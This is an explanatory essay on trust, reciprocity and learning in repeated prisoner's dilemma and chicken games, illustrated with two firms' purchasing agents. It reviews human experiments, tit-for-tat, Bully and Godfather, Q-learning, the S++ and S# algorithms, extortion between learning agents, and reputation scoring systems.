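The program matched the original data well. Its round-by-round outcomes had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, but the researchers had adjusted the program to fit those data. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics and Transfer of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*, Collins, Juvina and colleagues set a harder test by publishing the program's predictions for a new experiment before they ran the experiment.

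The participants were 320 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played two 50-round games with the pump maker's payoffs and earned $1 plus up to $2 more depending on their score. They believed their partner was another worker, but it was a program that behaved the same way throughout both games. The games came in four orders (the prisoner's dilemma twice, chicken twice, or one of each in either order). The program used one of two strategies, at a high or low level of trustworthiness, which made 16 conditions with 20 people in each.

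One strategy was tit-for-tat. The other, Pavlov-tit-for-tat, combines it with a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move that gained points and changes one that lost them. The researchers had designed the combination because people in earlier games were slower than tit-for-tat to stop exploiting a cooperative partner. The two strategies differ in only one case:

| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Pavlov-tit-for-tat |
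|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| It cooperated, the person defected | Defect | Defect |
| It defected, the person cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect |

This difference makes it impossible to keep taking turns in chicken. Suppose the program defects and the person yields. It should be the person's turn to defect next, but the program defects again because it has just won 4 points. If the person defects too, both crash. Tit-for-tat keeps the turns going by copying the other player's last move, the same behaviour that prolongs a feud in the prisoner's dilemma.

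As the table shows, Pavlov-tit-for-tat cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection by either player would normally make it defect for the rest of the game. To vary the partners' trustworthiness, the researchers made highly trustworthy ones cooperate in some randomly chosen rounds and untrustworthy ones defect in them. There were 5 such rounds per game with tit-for-tat and 17 with Pavlov-tit-for-tat. An untrustworthy Pavlov-tit-for-tat partner would therefore keep defecting after its first random defection. If the 17 random defections were equally likely to fall in any round, the first would come in about the third round, and 80 of the 320 people would have spent nearly all of each game with a constant defector.

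People noticed how their partners behaved. On a five-point scale, their average trust was 4.02 in trustworthy partners and 3.29 in untrustworthy ones. It was 3.85 in partners that played tit-for-tat and 3.46 in those that played Pavlov-tit-for-tat, though the two also differed in how often they moved at random. Trust in the partner after the first game predicted how much people cooperated in the second, but accounted for only 10% of the variation. Their general tendency to trust others, reported before playing, didn't predict their cooperation.

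### Where the predictions failed

The correlation between the predictions and people's play was 0.66, down from 0.87 on the original data, and the average error roughly doubled. The overall figure hides large differences between conditions:

| Correlation between predictions and people | Prisoner's dilemma first | Chicken first |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy Pavlov-tit-for-tat partner | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
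| Other partners | 0.29 to 0.68 | −0.03 to 0.48 |

The program predicted people's play best when their partner almost always defected. Most people end up defecting against such a partner, so their play isn't hard to predict. With the other partners, the program did worse when chicken came first, and in three conditions its predictions had essentially no correlation with what people did.

People who started with chicken were less likely than the program to keep defecting after a crash, and more likely to keep cooperating after their partner had exploited them. The researchers suggest that people cared more about crashes because their pay depended on their score, whereas the original participants had received a fixed fee. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. The program's reward rule for distrust may also explain the difference. It scores only the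 difference between the two payoffs, so a crash in which each side loses 4 points counts as 0, the same as mutual cooperation.

The program also predicted that playing one game first would not help with the other, and here it was mostly right. Since nobody could take turns with Pavlov-tit-for-tat, the researchers looked for a carry-over only with tit-for-tat:

| Outcome and partner | Predicted: game played first | Predicted: game played second | People: game played first | People: game played second |
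|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns in chicken, trustworthy partner | 32% | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Taking turns in chicken, untrustworthy partner | 10% | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, trustworthy partner | 49% | 41% | 34% | 35% |
| Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, untrustworthy partner | 11% | 3% | 16% | 30% |

Playing the other game first didn't make people take turns more in chicken. The only significant increase was in the last row, which the researchers attributed to people repeating the mutual cooperation they had learned in chicken. Even that increase is doubtful, because they report mutual cooperation in the second game as 30% in one place and 15% in another, apparently for the same 20 people, and at 15% there would be no increase. Their significance tests also treated the 50 rounds as if they were independent, which exaggerates the evidence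 from 20 people.

The carry-over may have disappeared because a scripted partner doesn't learn to trust anyone. But the games were also a quarter as long, and taking turns in chicken was worth only half a point a round more than mutual cooperation, compared with 3.5 points in the original experiment. The new results can't separate these explanations.

### Did the program need trust?

A simpler program might have predicted people just as well, especially since the people's partners were also simple. The researchers tested five versions that kept the memory and the learned values but used the same reward rule throughout.

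| Version | Correlation with people | Average error | Conditions in which it beat the full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program with both totals | 0.66 | 0.19 | |
| Own payoff | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Own payoff − partner's payoff | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Joint payoff − partner's previous payoff | 0.32 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Joint payoff | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Partner's payoff | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0 |

The full program did best overall, although a version that simply valued its own payoff beat it in a quarter of the conditions. The simpler versions sometimes let their partners exploit them or got stuck in mutual defection, because they couldn't change their goals.

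This is good evidence that people's aims change during play, but weaker evidence that trust is what changes them. All five rival programs had fixed aims. A program that changed its aims for another reason, such as a run of bad scores, might have done as well as the full one, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test every simpler model.

They also tested a sixth version that kept the trust total and dropped trust-invest. Its correlation with people was 0.61, not far below the full program's 0.66. The two versions differed most clearly with the untrustworthy Pavlov-tit-for-tat partner. People occasionally kept cooperating with it despite long runs of defection, as the full program had predicted, while the version without trust-invest made fewer such attempts. In simulations where the partner changed strategy between games, the full program also spent less time in mutual defection,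 but the researchers had no human data to compare with this.

### When to trust a partner more than its record deserves

*Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021) defends offering peace to a player that has been defecting. Researchers usually recommend matching trust to trustworthiness, since too much trust leads to exploitation and too little wastes a useful partner. But when two players in a prisoner's dilemma keep defecting, each sees more evidence against the other, and if they trusted only as far as the evidence supported, they would continue to defect. To escape, one of them has to trust the other more than its record seems to justify, at least for a while.

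The pump maker's agent can work out what such an offer is worth. Suppose it is stuck in mutual defection at a continuation probability of 0.9 and sends sound parts for two weeks. If its partner is copying its moves, the agent loses 3 points in the first week and then gains 2 a week, for a net gain of 15. If its partner always defects, the agent loses 5.7. The offer is worthwhile if the chance that the partner is copying is above about 28%.

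A long run of mutual defection does little to lower the chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat and a constant defector make identical moves against an agent that keeps defecting. The program's trust total still falls in every one of those rounds, as if the partner had proved unreliable. Trust-invest partly corrects for this, so some of what looks like excessive trust may be a sensible response to a record that contains very little information.

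In chicken, yielding is a poor signal of goodwill, because an agent that was merely afraid of a crash would do the same.

The 2021 experiment looked for temporary over-trust in a different game, called a multi-arm trust game. In each of 120 rounds, a person divided 40 points between themselves and three receivers. A receiver got four times what the person sent and could return some of it. One receiver was available in every round, another in about one round in three and the third in about one in six. Points sent to an unavailable receiver came back unchanged. All three were programs, though half of the participants thought they were people. For 70 rounds each receiver returned 3 points for every point sent, and after that only 1 on average.

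During the first 70 rounds, people sent more and more to the receiver that was always available and less and less to the other two, although all three were equally generous. Juvina, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions*, had predicted that trust would fade without new evidence. But people may just have sent their points where they earned most. A point sent to the always-available receiver returned 3, while a point sent to the rarely available one returned about 1.3 on average.

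When the receivers became less generous, people sharply cut what they sent to the one they had trusted most and briefly sent more to the other two. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* interprets the increase as an attempt to build trust with partners they had previously distrusted. But the increase was too small and brief for the main statistical analysis to detect, and it came from 33 people, after the researchers had removed 11 of the original 44 for erratic-looking play. A simpler explanation is that people responded within about three rounds, when many of them would not yet have seen the other two receivers change, because those two were available less often. As far as they knew, those receivers still returned 3 points for each one sent, so their records justified sending them more.

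After the change, the version of the program with both totals fitted people's play best (a correlation of 0.83), followed by the version with only the trust total (0.61) and the version with neither (0.41). Before the change, all three did about equally well. This is a weaker test than the predictions for the 320 players, because the researchers fitted these versions to the same data. The experiment also couldn't show whether such offers repair trust, because the receivers were scripted never to respond to them.

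### What people's play can show about software

These experiments mainly show how people respond to a record of moves. They also give designers a mechanism to try, since the program plays from the same kind of record that a purchasing agent has. But a program that imitates people well may not earn much, because people make costly mistakes and a good imitation repeats them. The program was scored on how closely it resembled people, and a firm would care more about how well it did against exploiters and other software.

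People may also treat software differently from how they treat each other. In the multi-arm trust game, it made almost no difference whether they thought the receivers were people or computers. But in a repeated trust game, Tan, Li and Wu (2025, *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*) found that participants trusted human and AI partners about equally at first, then invested more with the AI and were more willing to continue after a loss. Earlier studies had found trust in people to be more resilient than trust in AI. So even people's trust in software shows no settled pattern that a designer could copy.

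Software that learns can also carry the wrong lessons from one game to another. *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* trained simulated agents with simple neural networks on one class of games, then had them play others. Agents cooperated more in new games if their earlier games had rewarded cooperation more than competition. Those trained on the prisoner's dilemma earned less in every class of game tested, whereas pairs of people became better at taking turns in chicken after playing the prisoner's dilemma.

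A designer who gave a purchasing agent the two-total mechanism would also have to decide what happens to the totals when the payoffs change. If the trust total moved by one point each week, a year of sound crates in the prisoner's dilemma would bring the pump maker's agent to a total of 52. If the game then became chicken and the valve maker's agent began to defect every week, the pump maker's agent could keep yielding for another year before the total fell to zero. The valve maker's agent may have been reliable only because retaliation was a believable threat in the old game, but the total does not record why it cooperated.

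## What can fixed strategies not do, and do learning agents do better?

A tit-for-tat agent keeps no running totals, so good results in one game can't distort its play in the next. But it responds in the same way whatever the payoffs are. Suppose the valve maker's agent cheats a tit-for-tat partner once and then goes back to sending sound parts. It gains 3 points that week in either game. The next week its partner retaliates, and it gets the sucker's payoff instead of the reward for mutual cooperation, which loses it 5 points in the prisoner's dilemma but only 2 in chicken. With a continuation probability of w, the expected net gain from cheating once is therefore 3 − 5w in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 − 2w in chicken. Tit-for-tat deters the cheat in the prisoner's dilemma when w is above 0.6, but it can't in chicken, however long the firms expect to trade, because 3 − 2w is always positive.

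At w = 0.9, an agent facing tit-for-tat can expect these totals:

| Reply to tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 |
| Cheat once, then cooperate | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Cheat every other week | 2.1 | 16.3 |
| Always defect | −5 | −32 |

The best of these replies in chicken is to cheat every other week. The two agents then take turns, which gives the tit-for-tat agent 13.7 instead of 10. In Littman and Stone's chicken game, where taking turns earns less than steady cooperation, tit-for-tat does deter cheating once w is above one third.

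Like permanent retaliation, tit-for-tat does badly in chicken against a partner that never yields. It crashes every week after the first, for an expected total of −37 at w = 0.9. Two tit-for-tat agents would also cooperate forever in chicken without finding out that taking turns is better, unless one packed the wrong crate and set off the echo that is so damaging in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Bully and Godfather

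In 2001, Littman and Stone tested a generalised tit-for-tat and a much blunter strategy against programs that learn. They used these payoffs:

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The blunt strategy, Bully, calculates a partner's best reply to each of its moves in a single round. It then always plays the move whose best reply gives Bully the highest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so Bully defects too. In chicken the best reply to a defector is to yield, so Bully defects and waits for its partner to yield.

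Godfather picks a pair of moves, one for each player, that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. It plays its own move as long as the partner plays the other. If the partner deviates, Godfather punishes it with the move that limits the partner to what it could guarantee itself. In these two games the chosen pair is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection, so Godfather behaves exactly like tit-for-tat.

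The partners used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each move. After every round, it updates the estimate for the move it just made, shifting it a tenth of the way towards the sum of the payoff it received and 0.9 times its highest estimate for the next round. It plays the move with the higher estimate, except in one round in ten, when it chooses at random. One version had no memory, while the other remembered its own last move and kept separate estimates of each move's value after cooperating and after defecting.

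Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds and over 100 runs:

| Average payoff per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Bully, facing a learner with memory | 1.20 | 3.37 |
| Godfather, facing a learner with memory | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Godfather, facing a learner without memory | 1.38 | 2.85 |
| Learner without memory, facing another | 1.18 | 2.45 |
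| Learner with memory, facing another | 1.20 | 2.87 |

Godfather taught the learner with memory to cooperate, because that learner could discover that cooperating in one round leads to better treatment in the next. The learner without memory couldn't connect its partner's move with its own earlier one, so in the prisoner's dilemma it mostly kept defecting. Godfather scored 2.95, just short of the 3 for mutual cooperation, because the learner with memory still defected by chance in one round out of twenty.

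Bully's 1.20 in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff for mutual defection plus a little from the learner's random acts of cooperation. In chicken, the learner came to yield because it lost less that way than by crashing, so Bully earned nearly the maximum of 3.5. The learner would have averaged about 1.5, half of what it could earn with Godfather.

Bully does well only against a partner that adapts. Two Bullies in chicken both defect in every round and earn 1 each, less than the 1.5 that either could get by yielding. With the pump maker's payoffs, each would lose 4 points a week. Bully also ends up with 1 a round against Godfather, which keeps punishing it, while two Godfathers earn 3 each. If the partner is either a learner with memory or a Godfather, Bully is the better choice only when the chance that the partner is a learner is above about 82%.

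### No rule is best against everyone

Much of tit-for-tat's fame comes from winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Axelrod also proved that no strategy is best against all partners if future payoffs matter enough.

An agent has to choose its first move before it has any evidence about which partner it faces, so any strategy does worse than it could have with either a partner that always defects or one that never forgives. An agent that sends sound parts on the first Monday loses out against the constant defector, and one that sends rejects loses out against the unforgiving partner.

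Being common doesn't make a strategy safe either. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the future matters enough. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if small numbers of newcomers always do worse than the agents already using it. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat and two kinds of newcomer arrive. One, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row. The other, suspicious tit-for-tat, opens with a defection and then copies its partner. With the pump maker's payoffs at w = 0.9:

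| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | −2.1 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 10 | 5 |

Tit-for-two-tats, the forgiving newcomer, does as well as tit-for-tat with the existing population. It does much better with the suspicious newcomer because it overlooks the opening defection, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates and starts a cycle of retaliation. So tit-for-two-tats can spread as long as a few suspicious agents keep arriving.

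But tit-for-two-tats is easy to exploit once a partner has worked out the rule. The partner can cheat every other week without defecting twice in a row, averaging 2.5 a week while its victim averages −1.5. The victim never changes its response, because its designer fixed the rule in advance.

An agent that hides its rule or keeps changing it can lose the chance to win cooperation. Godfather got cooperation only because the learner could work out how it would respond. The learner would have learned nothing from an agent that punished and rewarded at random. Littman and Stone give the example of American auctions for radio licences, where it was illegal for bidders to discuss their plans. Some bidders used their bids to threaten rivals, by showing that they would retaliate in one market if a rival competed with them in another. Such a threat works only if the rival understands and believes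 it. In the theorems on reputation for stubbornness, a player also gains by becoming predictable.

A designer should therefore ask what a partner would do if it knew the agent's rule perfectly. The best reply to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate, provided that w is above 0.6, so a firm that uses tit-for-tat has little reason to keep it secret. The best reply to tit-for-two-tats is to cheat every other week. In chicken, the best reply to Bully is to yield, but a second Bully won't yield.

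### Why two learners end up defecting

Learning how each partner behaves might help an agent avoid the weaknesses of a fixed rule, but it does not always do so. Two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma did as badly as two Bullies, apart from the effects of their random moves.

A learner without memory finds that shipping rejects earns more, whatever its partner has done recently, so it ships more of them. Its partner learns to do the same, and the payoffs from both moves fall. Neither learner can tell that its own behaviour caused the fall, because each estimates the value of its moves as though they had no effect on its partner's behaviour.

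Remembering its own last move helps a learner only if its partner responds to that move. Littman and Stone's learners remembered their own moves but not their partners', so neither could retaliate. In chicken they still cooperated most of the time. A preliminary look suggested a cycle of a few dozen rounds, in which a learner tries defecting, does well at first, does worse once its partner adapts, and goes back to cooperating until it forgets what it learned. When the learners had no memory, one of them usually ended up yielding permanently.

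*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) shows the same failure in a more complex setting. Two players share a small power grid that can't supply all of their daily tasks. The second player can do its most valuable task, worth 22.2 points, only if the first postpones a task worth 7. The first can do its most valuable task, worth 20.2, only if the second skips one worth 5.7. Two learning algorithms that ignored the history of play settled into a routine in which neither player ever did its most valuable task. An algorithm that offered a fair split and punished breaches did much better when paired with a copy of itself, but it did poorly with partners that didn't follow the split, because it couldn't learn.

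### Looking for a payoff that is good enough

The S-algorithm learns to cooperate while knowing only its own moves and payoffs. In Crandall (2005), *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games*, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, the algorithm doesn't estimate the value of each move at all. It keeps an aspiration level, the payoff it currently regards as good enough, and follows three steps:

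1. It starts with a high aspiration.
2. If the last payoff was at least as high as its aspiration, it repeats its move. Otherwise it picks a move at random.
3. It then shifts its aspiration slightly towards the payoff it received, by 1% of the difference in Crandall's experiments.

Suppose both purchasing agents use this method in the prisoner's dilemma and start with an aspiration of 4. At first, an agent is satisfied only when it defects while the other cooperates. This never lasts, because the other agent is dissatisfied and soon changes its move. Repeated disappointing payoffs lower both aspirations. Once they are between 1 and −1, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both agents. From mutual defection, the agents take an average of eight weeks to reach it by chance, and then repeat it indefinitely. They could also settle for mutual defection if their aspirations fell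 below −1 first, but an aspiration takes at least 50 weeks to fall from 1 to −1, even if the agent receives the sucker's payoff every week.

Two copies of the algorithm learned to cooperate in all 50 trials of the prisoner's dilemma and all 50 of chicken. Q-learning and another standard algorithm always learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. However, Crandall set the starting aspirations in a favourable range that the agents could not have worked out from the information they had. A later version of the algorithm nudges its aspirations at random to avoid this problem.

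The method also has lasting drawbacks. It is slow. With the settings above, the purchasing agents would need roughly 120 weeks to lower their aspirations enough for mutual cooperation to satisfy them. It also often fails to find the best reply to a partner that doesn't learn. An agent whose aspiration has fallen to zero would be satisfied with 1 a week from an unconditional cooperator and might never discover that it could get 4. An agent also repeats any move that satisfies it, so it can't learn to take turns in the pump maker's chicken game.

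Nor does the algorithm's cooperation involve trust, since it doesn't even need to know that it has a partner.

### Choosing between strategies instead of moves

A successor, S++, applies the same test to whole strategies. It draws up a short list of strategies from the payoff table. Some are like Godfather, each offering a different division of the gains and punishing any breach. Others accept a division that the partner seems to want. The list also includes a cautious strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff, and a learner that predicts the partner's next move from the last pair of moves. S++ ignores any strategy that couldn't meet its aspiration, follows one of the rest for several rounds, and then adjusts its aspiration. It needs to know both players' payoffs and see its partner's moves, but not its partner's code.

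Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms across the 144 kinds of game that two players with two moves each can face. They ranked the algorithms by average payoff, among other measures:

| Rank by average payoff | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Godfather | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | 9 | 17 | 24 |
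| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 |

Godfather and win-stay, lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the whole set of games. They fell in the rankings as games got longer, and Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the strategies' failure to adapt. Bully did very well on average, but in the longest games it ranked 20th on its worst result against any partner. Q-learning needed tens of thousands of rounds to become competitive. S++ came first or second on all six measures at every game length.

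In chicken, S++ starts by trying to bully its partner. It keeps bullying a learner that gives in, but learns to yield to Bully. Two copies of S++ try to bully each other, fail, and then settle on cooperation. This sometimes took more than 50 rounds in the experiments in *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014). In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies learned to cooperate within 100 rounds. So when S++ cooperates in chicken, its partner learns mainly that S++ couldn't do better by bullying.

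Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also had 58 people play four games, including both of these, for at least 50 rounds each. The players didn't know whether their partner was a person or a program. S++ scored about as well with people as people did with one another, but neither scored very well. According to Crandall and colleagues, people and S++ reached the mutually cooperative outcome in under 30% of rounds.

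S# is a version of S++ that can send and respond to simple messages, such as proposals and threats, which aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. In a study with 66 people, allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. S# sent more threats and expressions of hatred and less praise than people did, but many participants couldn't tell whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, two copies of S++ cooperated about as often as people who could exchange messages.

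Crandall and colleagues trace the programs' advantage partly to loyalty and honesty. S# usually kept cooperating once cooperation was established, and usually did what it had said it would. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizeable share broke promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of programs if they had avoided both mistakes.

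S#'s success with people doesn't carry over to agents that have only a record of moves. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them, though it does much better with copies of itself. A copy has the same list of strategies, so it is likely to recognise a deal. Two firms that bought their agents from different suppliers could not count on the agents having the same strategies.

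### What learners with a fuller memory settle on

A Q-learner that remembers both players' last moves can retaliate, so it has more to learn than Littman and Stone's agents did. It can follow any of 16 rules that map the last pair of moves to a next move. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) worked out which of these rules two learners could both follow without either learning to switch. Only three qualify in general: always defecting; grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation and so never cooperates again after a defection; and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round.

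Tit-for-tat isn't on the list. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents have fallen into a feud at w = 0.9 and it is the pump maker's turn to retaliate. It can expect a total of 2.1 if it continues the feud, or 10 if it lets the offence go and restores cooperation. A learner would discover this and start to forgive. But because forgiving always works against tit-for-tat, the learner may come to cooperate unconditionally, and its partner can then learn to exploit it.

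Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, get the same result for a family of prisoner's dilemmas in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. They find that grim can last if the weight on the next round is above c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift if it is above c/(b − c). In their simulations, learners that started out defecting often came to play win-stay, lose-shift. Grim was more fragile, because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation for good.

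The pump maker's prisoner's dilemma belongs to this family. Sending a sound crate loses the sender 3 points and gains the receiver 5. Grim therefore needs a continuation probability above 0.6, but win-stay, lose-shift would need one above 1.5, which is impossible. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a cheat with only one week of mutual defection, so the cheat gains 3 points and then loses 2. If a sound crate were worth 7 points to the receiver, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift would be 0.75. With the actual payoffs, the only cooperative rule that two such learners could both keep is grim, which never forgives a defection.

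In the pump maker's chicken game the result is reversed. There, a week of mutual defection costs a cheat 5 points, so win-stay, lose-shift does deter cheating when w is above 0.6:

| What a cheat loses a week later | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Partner plays tit-for-tat | 5 | 2 |
| Partner plays win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 5 |

The cheat can't escape the crash by yielding for a week either, because its partner would win that round and defect again. Each rule therefore deters cheating in the game where the other fails. This calculation shows only what two agents could keep doing, not that learners would learn to do it. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), some pairs of learners playing repeated chicken settled on fixed moves, while others kept mixing the two moves in one of two characteristic proportions.

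Learners that keep experimenting never settle permanently on one rule. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore ask how much of their time two such learners spend cooperating. A learner gives up a rule when a run of chance results reverses the order of its estimates for two moves. This rarely happens when the estimates are far apart, so the learners keep that rule for longer. By comparing the gaps for win-stay, lose-shift with those for constant defection, Meylahn and Schäfer could predict fairly accurately which rule would dominate in simulations. Cooperation dominated under some settings.

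They study this because companies let algorithms set prices, and customers pay more when two sellers' algorithms cooperate to keep prices high. The finding is good news for the pump maker and the valve maker only because nobody outside the swap loses when both send sound parts.

How much a learner experiments can matter as much as the payoffs. Too little experimenting can make cooperation look more stable than it is. Geng and colleagues show that two learners without memory can appear to cooperate if they start with optimistic estimates and rarely try anything else, because they don't test defection often enough to notice that it would earn them more. With the pump maker's payoffs, this can happen when fewer than about 22% of moves are exploratory. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) also found that, when defection damages a shared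 environment, agents that explored more were better able to restore cooperation after it collapsed.

Learning agents need a great deal of practice. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports runs of a million rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Even over that many rounds, a pair that learned quickly but never reached stable behaviour earned about 17% more in total than a pair that slowly reached the best outcome. If two firms dealt with each other once a week, a million rounds would take about 19,000 years, so they would have to train their agents in simulation, against partners that might be nothing like the ones they later meet.

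### Training against many kinds of partner

Giving an agent a model of how its partner learns can speed up learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers in 2018 built agents that considered how their own moves would affect a partner's next update. To the researchers' surprise, these agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, where ordinary learners had kept defecting. A 2022 method shaped the partner's learning without an explicit model of it. Some current work still relies on modelling. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), for example, an agent models its opponent to decide whether to keep cooperating.

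*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that practice with varied partners can be enough for learning agents to learn to cooperate with each other. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far. They played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half of them against another learning agent and half against a simple program whose chance of cooperating after each possible pair of moves was set at random. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer this from the partner's moves.

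Two changes to the training made the agents defect instead. One was to remove the simple programs, so that each agent practised only against another learner. The other was to tell the agents at the start of each game who their partner was and, if it was a simple program, the exact rule it followed.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, in which one player makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate but keeps most of the gains. The valve maker's agent that sent rejects every fourth week, and threatened permanent defection if challenged, was an extortioner. The researchers tested the explanation in stages:

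1. They trained an agent only against the simple programs. It learned to identify its partner during a game and adapt to it.
2. They froze that agent, so that it could still adapt within a game but no longer learned from one game to the next. A new agent trained against it learned to extort it.
3. They set two extortioners to play each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and over further training both became cooperative.

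Agents that already know their partner's identity don't need to adapt during a game, so an extortioner has no adaptation to exploit. In this account, cooperation arises when each agent can put pressure on the other and is vulnerable to pressure itself. Neither has to care about the other's payoff, and both may still be willing to exploit a weaker partner.

The evidence comes from one game with simple practice partners, and results could differ in the game of chicken, where pressure can end in a crash. The second stage also suggests a risk for firms. A purchasing agent that has finished training and adapts only within each relationship is in much the same position as the frozen agent. A partner that could practise against copies of it, or learn from enough of its past dealings, might find out how to keep it cooperating on poor terms.

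## Does a reputation help when partners change?

So far the pump maker and the valve maker have met every Monday, so a firm that received rejects could retaliate. Suppose they join a marketplace of several hundred firms that pairs each firm with a different partner every week. A firm that ships rejects will probably never meet that partner again, so it has a reason to behave well only if later partners find out what it did and respond. In theory, a shared record of past behaviour can make cooperation worthwhile even among strangers, but learning algorithms and language models have made much less use of such records in experiments than the theory allows.

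### Turning a record into a score

The marketplace could score each firm by the share of its crates that were sound, but a newcomer would then have a perfect score after one good crate. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, adds one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to every record:

score = (cooperations + 1) ÷ (all moves + 2)

An agent that has cooperated in 8 of 10 moves scores 9/12, or 0.75, and an agent with no record scores 0.5. The score is the probability that the agent cooperates next, assuming that this probability never changes and that every value was equally likely before the agent's first move.

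Agents can change, though. After 50 sound crates and then 5 bad ones in a row, a firm still scores 0.89. A designer can correct for this by giving old evidence less weight. If each move loses 10% of its weight every week, the same firm scores 0.57. But the total weight then never exceeds that of ten new moves, so even twenty years of honest dealing can't raise a score above 0.92. A cheat also recovers quickly, since ten more sound crates would bring this firm back to 0.80.

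Yu and Singh's rating runs from −1 to +1 and starts at 0. Cooperation adds a fraction α of the distance between the rating and +1. A defection has a separate size, β, and changes a rating that is above β as follows:

new rating = (old rating − β) ÷ (1 − β)

Similar rules apply to negative ratings. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, eight good crates raise a firm's rating to 0.57. One bad crate then lowers it to 0.39, and the firm needs four more good crates to make up the loss.

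A patient cheat can exploit this rule. Each sound crate multiplies the rating's distance from +1 by 0.9, and each bad crate divides it by 0.7. Four sound crates multiply the distance by 0.66, which more than makes up for one bad crate. A firm that cheats every fifth week therefore gradually approaches full trust, and its rating reaches 0.73 after 100 weeks and 20 bad crates. Its beta score would settle at about 0.8, which matches how often it cooperates.

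Salehi-Abari and White, in *The Relationship of Trust, Demand, and Utility*, call an agent like this a con man. In their simulations, customers that used Yu and Singh's rating, a beta score or either of two other well-known models kept buying from it. They recommend a version of Yu and Singh's rating called AER, in which every defection permanently lowers α and raises β. With one plausible setting, the first bad crate changes α from 0.1 to 0.07 and β from 0.3 to 0.37. This discourages con men but also punishes honest firms for mistakes. A firm that packs the wrong crate 2% of the time would make about five mistakes in 250 weeks, after which each sound crate would close 0.6% of the distance to full trust, compared with 10% at the start.

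### Four suppliers with the same score

These four suppliers all have a beta score of 0.75:

| Supplier | Record | What a new partner might expect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Meant to send ten sound crates but packed two wrongly | Occasional mistakes |
| B | Sent eight good crates of washers and cheated on two crates of turbine shafts | Good washers and bad shafts |
| C | Sent eight sound crates, and rejects to two known cheats | Sound parts for anyone honest |
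| D | Sent two sound crates and has no other record | Hard to tell |

Supplier A's problem is skill, and supplier B's is intent. Babashov and Gini (2026) note in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma* that some trust models score the two separately. The marketplace could also weight each crate by its value. If a crate of shafts is worth 20 crates of washers, supplier B's score falls from 0.75 to 0.18. The drawback of splitting a record by skill, intent or type of product is that each score is then based on fewer moves.

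A score also doesn't record which game an agent earned it in. An agent that takes turns perfectly in chicken defects half the time, so its score stays near 0.5, the same as a stranger's. An agent that always yields has a score close to 1, which in chicken shows others that they can exploit it.

### Whether the partner deserved it

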